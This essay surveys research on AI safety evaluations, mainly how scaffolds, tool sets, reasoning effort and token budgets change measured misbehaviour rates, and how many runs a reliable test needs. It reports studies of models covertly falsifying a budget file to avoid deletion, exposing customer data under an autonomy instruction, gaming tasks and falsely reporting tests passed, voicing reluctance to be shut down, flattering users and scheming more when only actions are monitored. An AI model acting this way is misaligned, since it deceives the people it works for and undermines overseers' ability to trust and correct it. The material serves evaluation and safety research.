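He then built a variant that appended the options to every worker's prompt, and ran it on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. If D, M and P are the numbers of safe answers with the direct call, ordinary map-reduce and the option-preserving variant, the share of the loss that the variant recovers is

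(P − M) / (D − M)

For Opus 4.6, D was 189, M was 157 and P was 186, so restoring the options recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. The share recovered was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Missing options therefore probably explain most of the loss for some models but not all. The variant also told the workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

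Unreadable answers account for some of the remaining loss. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the scoring software could not find a choice in it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, that happened with 5.7% of Opus 4.6's map-reduce answers and 0.3% of its direct ones. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus 4.6's map-reduce loss from 14.7 points to 10.7. For Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct, excluding them turns a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

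The same fault could occur in misalignment tests of agents. In the audit-log test, a scaffold might hand the database move to a sub-agent. If the rule about the log is in the user's message and the scaffold doesn't pass it on, the sub-agent will break a rule it never received, and the transcript will look like misconduct. In Gringras's scaffolds, the benchmark's general instructions did reach the workers because they were in the system prompt. An evaluator can easily check what each sub-agent received by logging the input to every call.

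### Multiple choice against open answers

In a separate experiment, Gringras posed 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored higher on safety, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower.

The format also changed which model looked best. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the two formats differ in scoring as well as in the question. This hardly matters to a reader comparing two published scores, because question format and scoring method usually change together.

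Open-ended BBQ questions produced safer answers than multiple-choice ones, but map-reduce raised DeepSeek's rate of biased answers on ambiguous BBQ questions from 2.7% to 28.9%. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones therefore does not seem to explain the harm. Map-reduce collects open answers to fragments of a question and then forces a choice, which is evidently different from asking an open question. The option-preserving variant is therefore better evidence about map-reduce than the format experiment is.

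### Large effects that cancel out

Map-reduce raised the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. The table gives Gringras's figures for the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
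| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The average is near zero because Llama 4's gain offsets Opus 4.6's loss. Opus leads Llama 4 by 38 points with a direct call but by only 2.4 with map-reduce, and it drops from first place to third. The scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model inside it, which is called an interaction. A uniform correction, such as subtracting two points for map-reduce, would be wrong for nearly every model here.

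The sub-questions may explain part of the difference. Opus 4.6 included the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for about half the items, and Llama 4 did so for about a quarter. Both models resisted the user far less often on those items. Gringras noticed this pattern after the fact, and it doesn't establish a cause.

The same cancelling affects his breakdown of the variance in all 60,112 scores, where the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The 15.1% largely reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The 0.5% is what remains after averaging over models and benchmarks, so it can be small even when scaffolds change individual scores a lot. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds.

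### Whether one number can rank the models

Suppose a regulator wanted a single safety score for each model, averaged over scaffolds and benchmarks. Such a score is useful if a model that does well on this mix would also do well on another mix of the same kind. The usual measure is the generalizability coefficient

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ)

where σ²ₘ is the variance of the lasting differences between models and σ²ₑ is the variance that comes from the particular scaffolds and benchmarks chosen. G runs from 0, where the ranking carries no information, to 1, where it would hold for any choice.

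Gringras estimates G at 0.251. His figures imply that the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in each model's average. The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, mainly because only five models had complete data. The ranking could therefore be anything from worthless to very good, so this score can't justify approving or blocking a model. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, he projects a G of only 0.51. Most of the instability comes from the benchmarks, because a model that resists stereotypes well may still flatter its users.

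These results support making tests comparable by running each model in several scaffolds and publishing its score in each one. Gringras recommends including at least one scaffold that breaks tasks up and using both question formats. A group that required everyone to test only by direct call would get comparable scores, but those scores would not show the 16.8-point drop for Opus 4.6.

These results have two limitations. Gringras built most of his software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when that model is excluded. More important here, the benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal. None of them gives a model a reason or the means to scheme, so effects of this size may not carry over to tests that do.

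### One tool removed from a scheming test

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) measured scheming in four realistic settings where an agent could covertly protect itself, acquire resources or guard its goals. In one, the agent summarises budget options for a user, and the cheapest is to delete the agent. They ran each condition 100 times (50 in one setting) and counted the runs where the agent covertly took the misaligned action.

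Baseline rates were near zero for every model in every setting, even with the strongest incentives, except that Gemini 3 Pro falsified the budget figures in 3 of 100 runs. That is not significantly more than 0 in 100, and a model with 0 in 100 could still have a true rate of almost 4%, so 100 runs are too few to rank the models at these rates.

Hopman and colleagues then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged initiative and persistence. Passages written for earlier scheming tests raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget setting from 3% to 91%. Passages from real products mostly had little effect, but one from the Comet browser raised the rate to 59%, and Gemini cited the passage in its reasoning to justify the deception. They kept that combination and changed one thing at a time. The intervals below assume 100 runs per condition.

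| Gemini 3 Pro in the budget setting | Scheming rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No added passage | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| Comet passage, all tools | 59% | 49% to 68% |
| Comet passage, file-editing tool removed | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| Comet passage, no tools | 63% | 53% to 72% |
| Comet passage, no threat of deletion | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| Comet passage, agent's analysis not decisive | 7% | 3% to 14% |

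Losing the ability to edit the file does not alone explain Gemini's fall to 7%, because an agent with no tools can't edit it either, and it schemed as often as one with all of them. Removing tools also affected other models differently. Hopman and colleagues conclude that the scheming does not come from a stable underlying goal, since it depends so heavily on details of the setup. They also warn that a low rate in one configuration gives little assurance about similar ones.

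Surprisingly, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes made scheming more common, apparently because it drew attention to the chance to alter the file first. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) report a related result from 400 generated scenarios. Several closed models schemed more when they learned that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. Ruan and colleagues also criticise earlier scheming tests, including the spreadsheet test, for relying on a handful of scenarios. The criticism is fair, since the tool result comes from one model with one prompt passage, which the researchers picked because it produced a high rate. But *SchemeArena* doesn't show how much scaffolds matter, because it runs every agent in the same framework.

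The result is a strong argument against relying on one fixed set of tools in a shared test. Two groups could use the same prompt, model and scenario and still publish 59% and 7% because only one of them included a file editor. Fixing the tool list would bring their results into agreement, but both groups could just as easily get 7% as 59%. A better protocol would run the agreed configuration and several close variants, such as the same agent with one tool removed at a time.

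### Five coding scaffolds and the settings they send

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding scaffolds, or "harnesses" in the paper's terms. Programmers use three of them, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, for real work, while Pi and Mini-SWE-agent are simpler. Each of the benchmark's 212 software tasks contains a trap, such as a user request for something prohibited or a harmful instruction in a file or a tool's output. Software, rather than a judge model, then checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether a planted password reached an outside server.

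Each task has a harmless twin that requires similar work. If a model fails the twin in any of four attempts, Feng and colleagues leave the task out of its safety score, since an agent may avoid harm only because it can't do the work. The harm rate is the share of remaining tasks where the agent caused harm in at least one of four runs, which is on average 9 points higher than the rate for a single run.

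| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |

Qwen3.8-Max does less harm than Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent but more in Claude Code. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce with about 200 tasks. GLM-5.3 looks far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in Mini-SWE-agent but considerably less safe in Codex. Kimi-K3's measured safety hardly changes between scaffolds.

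These differences come partly from the model settings each scaffold sends, not only from its tools and prompts. Feng and colleagues recorded each scaffold's requests to the model's API with a proxy, a program that relays and records traffic. They had a baseline configuration for each model, but only Mini-SWE-agent used it directly. The other four scaffolds sent their own settings.

| Scaffold | Reasoning effort requested for GPT-5.6 Sol | Temperature sent for GLM-5.3 | Output cap per call for Opus 4.8 |
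|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | Medium | 0 | 128,000 tokens |
| Codex | Low | None | Not run |
| Claude Code | Not run | None | 64,000 |
| OpenCode | Medium | None | 8,192 |
| Pi | None | None | 8,192 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly more harm in Codex, but it also ran there at low effort, so the difference could come from the scaffold, the effort setting or both. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when they turned on reasoning for Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent. Harm fell from 27% of runs to 23%, but the temperature had changed too.

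Temperature cannot explain GLM-5.3's 77.0% rate in Codex, because Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi also left temperature unset and the model's rates there were more than 30 percentage points lower. The Codex system prompt is a possible cause, since it tells the agent to keep going until the request is fully resolved. In one Codex transcript, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data, considered pausing, cited the instruction to work autonomously and made the change. In another run of the same task, it interpreted that instruction differently and stopped. If the prompt is responsible, it affects GLM-5.3 far more than Kimi-K3, whose overall rate in Codex is only a few points above its rates in the other scaffolds.

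Much of the harm the benchmark measures is misuse by the user or obedience to planted instructions. Only one of its nine risk types is close to the audit-log example. It covers false reports, such as claiming that tests passed when nobody ran them. Feng and colleagues also switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so the rates don't describe those products with their stricter safety modes on.

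Two tests that name the same scaffold may still have used different settings. Two groups could both report "GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort" from their configuration files even though one of them ran at low effort. A recording proxy solves this by capturing the settings actually sent to the model, and it needs no special access because it runs on the evaluator's own machine.

### Fixing one scaffold or testing several

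In other recent experiments, the effect of changing the scaffold also depended on the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often an agent damages correct work after a user falsely accuses it of a mistake. Moving from Claude Code to OpenCode raised Grok 4.5's rate from 27.3% to 43.1%. MiniMax-M3's rate was lower in all three alternatives to Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four scaffolds. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds. One Qwen model ranked first when a reviewer checked its work and last when it had to search for the rules, but the evidence for an interaction across all four models was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

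Stronger models may not be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a study of capability, Starace (2026) predicted that they would be, but Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on harder questions varied by 28 points between scaffolds, more than that of the smaller Claude models. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect that mostly hit Claude models in two of the three scaffolds. With those runs included, the gap is 14 points, so a fault in shared software can hide a scaffold effect as well as create one.

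Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out when extra scaffolds are worth the cost. They analysed 22 capability benchmarks with the same kind of coefficient as Gringras's G. If the aim is to rank complete systems, such as Opus in Claude Code against GPT in Codex, the rankings are very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. If the aim is to rank the underlying models, reliability falls to between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. For a test with nᵢ tasks and nₐ scaffolds, it is

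σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₘₐ/nₐ + σ²ᵣ/(nᵢnₐ))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘᵢ measures how much the models' relative standing depends on the task, σ²ₘₐ measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the σ²ₘᵢ and σ²ᵣ terms in the denominator but does not change σ²ₘₐ/nₐ. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1.

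Suppose all four variances are equal and an evaluator can do 200 runs per model. Running 200 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.50, while running 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds gives 0.78. The formula describes scores on capability tests, and nobody appears to have estimated these variances for scheming, where low baseline rates would require many more runs in each scaffold.

The choice of scaffold therefore depends on the claim. To compare the safety of products, evaluators should test each model in its own scaffold and report the result as belonging to the two together. If they want to say which model is safer, they need each model's rates in several scaffolds that all the models share. One fixed scaffold is enough for a controlled experiment, such as testing whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the last, provided that the evaluator limits the claim to that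 scaffold.

Testing every model in every scaffold is not always possible. Feng and colleagues left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex because each product discards reasoning data that the other company's model needs at the next step. In one check, GPT-5.5 returned its reasoning in encrypted form and Claude Code sent none of it back, so the model lost its earlier reasoning after every command. A relay that stores and restores the data can fix this for Claude in Codex, but the test then no longer measures Codex as people use it.

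## Varying reasoning effort: does more thinking change misbehaviour?

To tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol's slightly higher harm rate in Codex came from the product or from the lower reasoning effort, an evaluator needs to isolate the effect of effort. Evaluators usually do this by running the same test at several effort levels and changing nothing else.

More reasoning could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves because its first idea is bad, reasoning gives it time to reconsider. If the misbehaviour takes planning, such as working out that an audit log is the obstacle and that the manager won't check it, more reasoning should make it more common. Published sweeps of reasoning effort have shown both increases and decreases, and several showed no effect.

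### Sweeps that found an effect

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. They gave open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose between the honest and the deceptive option, either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised the probability of the honest answer, and longer reasoning generally raised it further.

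The arguments in the reasoning did not seem to be what made the models honest. When another model read the reasoning with the decision removed, it predicted honest decisions with about 97% accuracy but deceptive ones with only 53%, which is close to guessing. Deceptive answers were also much more likely than honest ones to change when Yuan and colleagues reworded the question or ran it again. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, so generating more text tends to move a model away from them. A deceptive answer at one effort level might therefore have disappeared on a second run at the same level.

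Outside testers usually work with named effort levels rather than sentence counts. Yuan and colleagues tested these levels on Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning made the model more honest, but the choice between low, medium and high made a negligible difference. They also measured which option a model recommends, which may differ from what it would do as an agent under pressure.

The tasks in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) are closer to the audit-log test. Specification gaming means getting a high score in a way the developer or user did not intend. One of the eight settings tests whether a model asked to summarise a set of articles invents a summary for an empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

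All six models in the effort sweep gamed the task more often at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But they were all tested on the same eight settings, so their results aren't fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Every model also had at least one setting where it gamed less with more effort. In the sales setting, the two Claude models gamed less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more.

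The choice of effort levels also mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had their highest or joint-highest gaming rates with reasoning off. Comparing only low and high effort would suggest that reasoning increases gaming in these models, while comparing only "off" and "high" would show a decrease or no change. In OpenAI's test, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, so the direction can depend on the scenario even for a single model.

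Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one is a poor substitute for varying one model's reasoning effort, because any difference may come from training rather than from how long each model reasons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised gaming by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

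An older result is mainly of historical interest because all the models tested are now out of date. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would accept being switched off and replaced, and varied the reasoning budget up to 16,384 tokens. As reasoning grew longer, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47%, o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71–72%.

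The self-preservation task was one of 15 safety tasks, and Gema and colleagues focused on it because it had the clearest trends. Most of the others showed flat or noisy trends, so the Sonnet 4 result is weak evidence about reasoning and self-preservation in general. They also set the reasoning budget partly with phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", so the prompt's wording changed along with the budget. Expressing reluctance about being switched off is also different from acting to prevent it.

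The largest effect comes from a version of *Among Us* that Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built in Minecraft for *Lies We Can See*. Two hidden impostors try to kill six crewmates without giving themselves away. GPT-5-mini won 58% of its matches as an impostor at the original effort setting, but 21% (5 of 24) at high effort. Its plans show that it kept postponing kills until there were no witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks and win.

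The drop in win rate is statistically significant, but win rate doesn't measure how often the model deceives. An impostor that spends the match pretending to work may deceive the others just as much as one that kills and lies about it. Ahn and colleagues describe the result as exploratory because it covers only one model.

### Sweeps that found no effect

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared medium and high effort across ten topics and found no systematic difference in how often models went along with manipulative prompts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would leave code alone when asked to fix a bug that did not exist. The model did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference than changing the effort level.

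The second result rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so if the runs at each level were independent, the true change from the lowest level to the highest could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 14. The study also tested whether the rates rose in order and got a p-value of 0.083, the lowest this test can give with four levels. Four rates can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those are perfectly ordered (one rising and one falling), so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/24. An analysis of the individual runs would make better use of the data.

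Scheming may also be too rare for a sweep to detect any change. Hopman and colleagues found baseline rates near zero in realistic settings, and if effort doubled a rate of 0.5%, a sweep with 100 runs per level would almost certainly miss it. In 2026, some independent researchers varied effort in scheming tests, along with the scenario, the goal and other conditions. They compared models' behaviour when the prompt described an evaluation with their behaviour when it described real deployment, and the gap was close to zero in almost all conditions. However, the gap would not change if effort raised both rates equally, so this result is only weak evidence about whether effort affects scheming.

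### Checking that the setting took effect

A flat result can also mean that the model reasoned about as much at every level. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. They wanted to know whether models spend more tokens on problems that take people longer, but first they checked whether the setting had changed the amount of reasoning. For each model and task, they calculated

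Δ = (mean reasoning tokens at high effort) / (mean reasoning tokens at low effort)

On arithmetic, Δ was about 1.0, so "high" and "low" effort were in practice the same condition. The setting mattered more on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but even there the change was small compared with the differences between tasks.

Hu and Wang conclude that the effort level sets an upper limit on reasoning, while training determines how much of it the model uses. If low effort allowed 1,000 tokens and high effort 8,000, a model that needed 300 for a problem would stop at 300 under both. Hu and Wang infer this from output length, and the models may respond weakly to the setting for some other reason. In either case, an evaluator who reports only the effort level could conclude that reasoning doesn't matter when the setting had barely changed how much the model reasoned. The ratio also has to be checked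 on the test itself, because changing the level may have little effect on arithmetic but a large effect on a long agent task.

It may be tempting to ignore the levels and sort the transcripts by how long the model actually reasoned. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, show why this answers a different question. They asked each question at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

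error = bias² + variance

Error consists of bias, which is consistent across runs (such as always choosing the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes from run to run. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error. Among repeated runs of the same question with the same reasoning budget, those with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent. Raising the budget reduced incoherence, but the effect was much smaller.

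One possible explanation is that a model reasons longer when it is undecided, which would make the length a symptom of the inconsistency, not its cause. Likewise, the longest transcripts in a misalignment test might contain the most misbehaviour even if raising the effort level would not increase it. It is safer to compare the effort levels that the evaluator assigned and report the average tokens used at each one. Gema and colleagues plotted their budget experiments this way.

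### What went wrong in one careful sweep

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tests whether models follow American employment law when an employer pushes them to break it. The model has to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 are unlawful, such as "Are you pregnant?" In some versions, a memo puts pressure on the model, such as a hiring manager's request to look into candidates' home situation and health, or a company policy that requires it. The score is the percentage of chosen questions that are unlawful.

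Under the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.4% with reasoning suppressed, while human resources professionals scored 11.6% on the same task. A model that follows the memo is obeying its operator, so the task tests legal compliance more than misalignment. However, the problems in the reasoning experiment could occur in any test that varies reasoning effort.

That experiment had 2,700 trials, 100 for each combination of three models, three effort settings and three memo conditions (no memo or one of two memos). Without a memo, every rate was about 2% or lower. The table gives the results with the memos, and its last column compares each low-effort trial with the matching trial with reasoning off.

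| Model and memo | Reasoning off | Low effort | High effort | Median change, off to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, manager | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% | +6 points |
| Qwen3 235B, manager | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, manager | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

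The clearest finding is that turning on reasoning made Gemini and Qwen follow the unlawful policy more often. Sonnet's average under the policy memo also rose, from 14.5% to 17.3%, but the temperature changed too. The trials with reasoning off used a temperature of 0, while Anthropic's interface required a temperature of 1 when reasoning was on. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that either change could have caused the rise. Running the reasoning-off trials at a temperature of 1 would have removed this ambiguity. The further rise from 17.3% to 22.8% does not have the same problem, because both settings used a temperature of 1.

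The amount of reasoning was also uncertain. Under the policy memo, Gemini used about twice as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but Qwen used only 11% more, so it is not surprising that Qwen's rates at the two levels were almost identical. Anthropic's usage data did not count reasoning tokens, so Nghiem and colleagues measured the length of the returned reasoning text, which grew from 908 to 2,954 characters. If that text was a summary, its length is only a rough guide to how much the model reasoned. Gemini's "off" setting requested a budget of one token, but Google Cloud's minimum for this model is 128, so the baseline may have included some reasoning.

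Gemini's result under the manager's memo is harder to interpret because its average fell from 51.1% to 35.5%, an apparent improvement, but the median change was zero. To see how both can be true, suppose that in 100 matched pairs of trials, 25 fall by 80 points, 20 rise by 20 and 55 stay the same. The average falls by 16 points, but the median change is zero, and a sign test, which only counts rises and falls, finds no significant difference between 25 and 20.

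Nghiem and colleagues found no significant difference with a sign test either (p = 0.35), and correctly concluded that the fall was not consistent across trials. But a sign test ignores the size of each change, so this result doesn't show that the fall in the average was due to chance. In the made-up example, the average change has a 95% interval of about −23 to −9 points if all 100 pairs are independent. HireWatch's 100 trials per condition were 20 jobs with five repeats each, and at a temperature of 0 the repeats may be nearly identical. If the example contained only 20 independent pairs, the interval would be roughly −33 to +1 points. An evaluator should therefore report the average change with an interval that treats repeats of the same scenario as a group, and show how the individual changes are distributed.

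Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Nghiem and colleagues gave any trial where the model returned no questions a score of 0%, the same score as a list of 25 lawful questions. Under the policy memo, Sonnet returned no questions in 5% of trials with reasoning off, 10% at low effort and 4% at high effort. Without these trials, its violation rates are 15.3%, 19.2% and 23.8%. The rate rises with effort whether or not these trials are counted, but if refusals had risen steadily with effort, they could have hidden an increase in violations among the remaining trials. Nghiem and colleagues published the refusal figures separately, so readers can check for this.

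### A sweep for the audit-log test

An evaluator could apply these lessons to the audit-log test as follows:

- Write many versions of the story, with different companies, rules and deadlines, and run every version at every effort level. Each version can then be compared with itself.
- Use a temperature that the model accepts at every level, including with reasoning off. Set the effort through the API and not with phrases in the prompt, and keep the tools, scaffold and judge the same.
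- Set the cap on output well above the longest reasoning the model produces, so that it doesn't cut off high-effort runs.
- Mix the levels together in time. If all the low-effort runs take place on Monday and all the high-effort runs on Friday, a change to the service in between will look like an effect of effort.
- Record the reasoning tokens for every run, or the total output tokens if the provider gives no separate count, and publish the average for each level beside the misbehaviour rate.
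- Count false reports, admitted violations, refusals and unfinished runs separately.

Even this design does not isolate reasoning completely. For example, Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort, so a change in the misbehaviour rate may come from the number of actions rather than the reasoning before each one. Recording the number of actions would at least show whether it changed.

### How many runs a sweep needs

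Suppose the rate of false reports is 5% at low effort and 10% at high effort. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs at each level. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n is about 430. Testing four models at four levels takes 16 such groups of runs, or cells, and therefore about 6,900 runs for a single scenario. The table shows how much this depends on the rates.

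| Rates to tell apart | Runs per cell | Total for four models at four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | about 37,000 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 | about 6,900 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | about 4,600 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 | about 1,200 |

HireWatch's 100 trials per cell were enough to detect Qwen's large increase under the policy memo. With a 5% baseline, however, 100 independent runs per cell would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to about 17%.

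These figures are for one planned comparison. Four levels of reasoning effort allow six comparisons per model, or 24 for four models, and some would probably look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 24 corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 850 runs per cell, or 13,500 in total. Deciding in advance which comparison matters most takes fewer runs.

Running each version of the story at both effort levels and comparing the results can reduce the number of runs needed, but how much depends on the behaviour. Suppose half the versions never trigger a false report, while the other half trigger one in 10% of runs at low effort and 20% at high effort. Matching the versions then reduces the number of runs needed at each level only from about 430 to about 400, because most of the variation is between runs of the same version. If instead each version either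 always or never triggers a false report at a given level, and every version that triggers one at low effort also does so at high effort, about 150 matched pairs are enough. Each pair would have to use a different version, since repeating a version would add no information.

Testing only the lowest and highest levels would halve the number of runs, to about 3,400 for four models. But this would miss a rate that rises and then falls, as Gemini's did under the policy memo. For models that allow reasoning to be turned off, testing three levels (off, low and high) is a reasonable compromise and would take about 5,200 runs.

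Comparing two models means testing whether effort affects them differently, which takes still more runs. Suppose higher effort raises model A's misbehaviour rate from 5% to 10% and leaves model B's at 5%. An evaluator who finds a significant change in A but not in B has not yet shown that the models differ, because B's rate might also have risen without reaching significance. Testing the difference between the two changes requires about 730 runs for each model at each effort level.

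## Matched token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's method

An agent at high reasoning effort often takes more actions than the same agent at low effort, and agents from different developers can differ even more in how long they keep working. A matched-budget comparison therefore gives every model the same token allowance. The most thorough example is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which measures how scores change as the allowance grows. The study measures capability (whether models can solve tasks), not misalignment, so misalignment testers can borrow much of its method but not its results.

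### How the comparison works

The main experiment ran three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. Much stronger models now exist. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), both Astra models completed a simulated network attack in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than all six models in the experiment, never did.

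All six models ran in one simple ReAct scaffold built in Inspect, with the same prompts. Three features let them work for a long time:

- Large token budgets. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens in all, depending on the benchmark.
- Context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns and the run continued.
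- Repeated submissions. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A judge model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent.

In one condition, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times per condition.

McFadyen and colleagues drew the results as curves. Let sᵢ be the best score in run i, and κᵢ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. For N runs, the curve is

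S(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, S(t) is the share of runs that had solved their task by the time they had used t tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget too. This assumes that a model with 1 million tokens works in the same way as one with 10 million, which may be false if the scaffold tells the model how much it has left.

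### What larger budgets changed

The gains below are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, measured from the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
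| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its typical budget is already large. All six models were still improving on that benchmark when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget.

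Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore make the gap between generations look smaller. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives an example from hacking tasks. It uses the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less. Over the past year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a group that tested only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the pace of progress.

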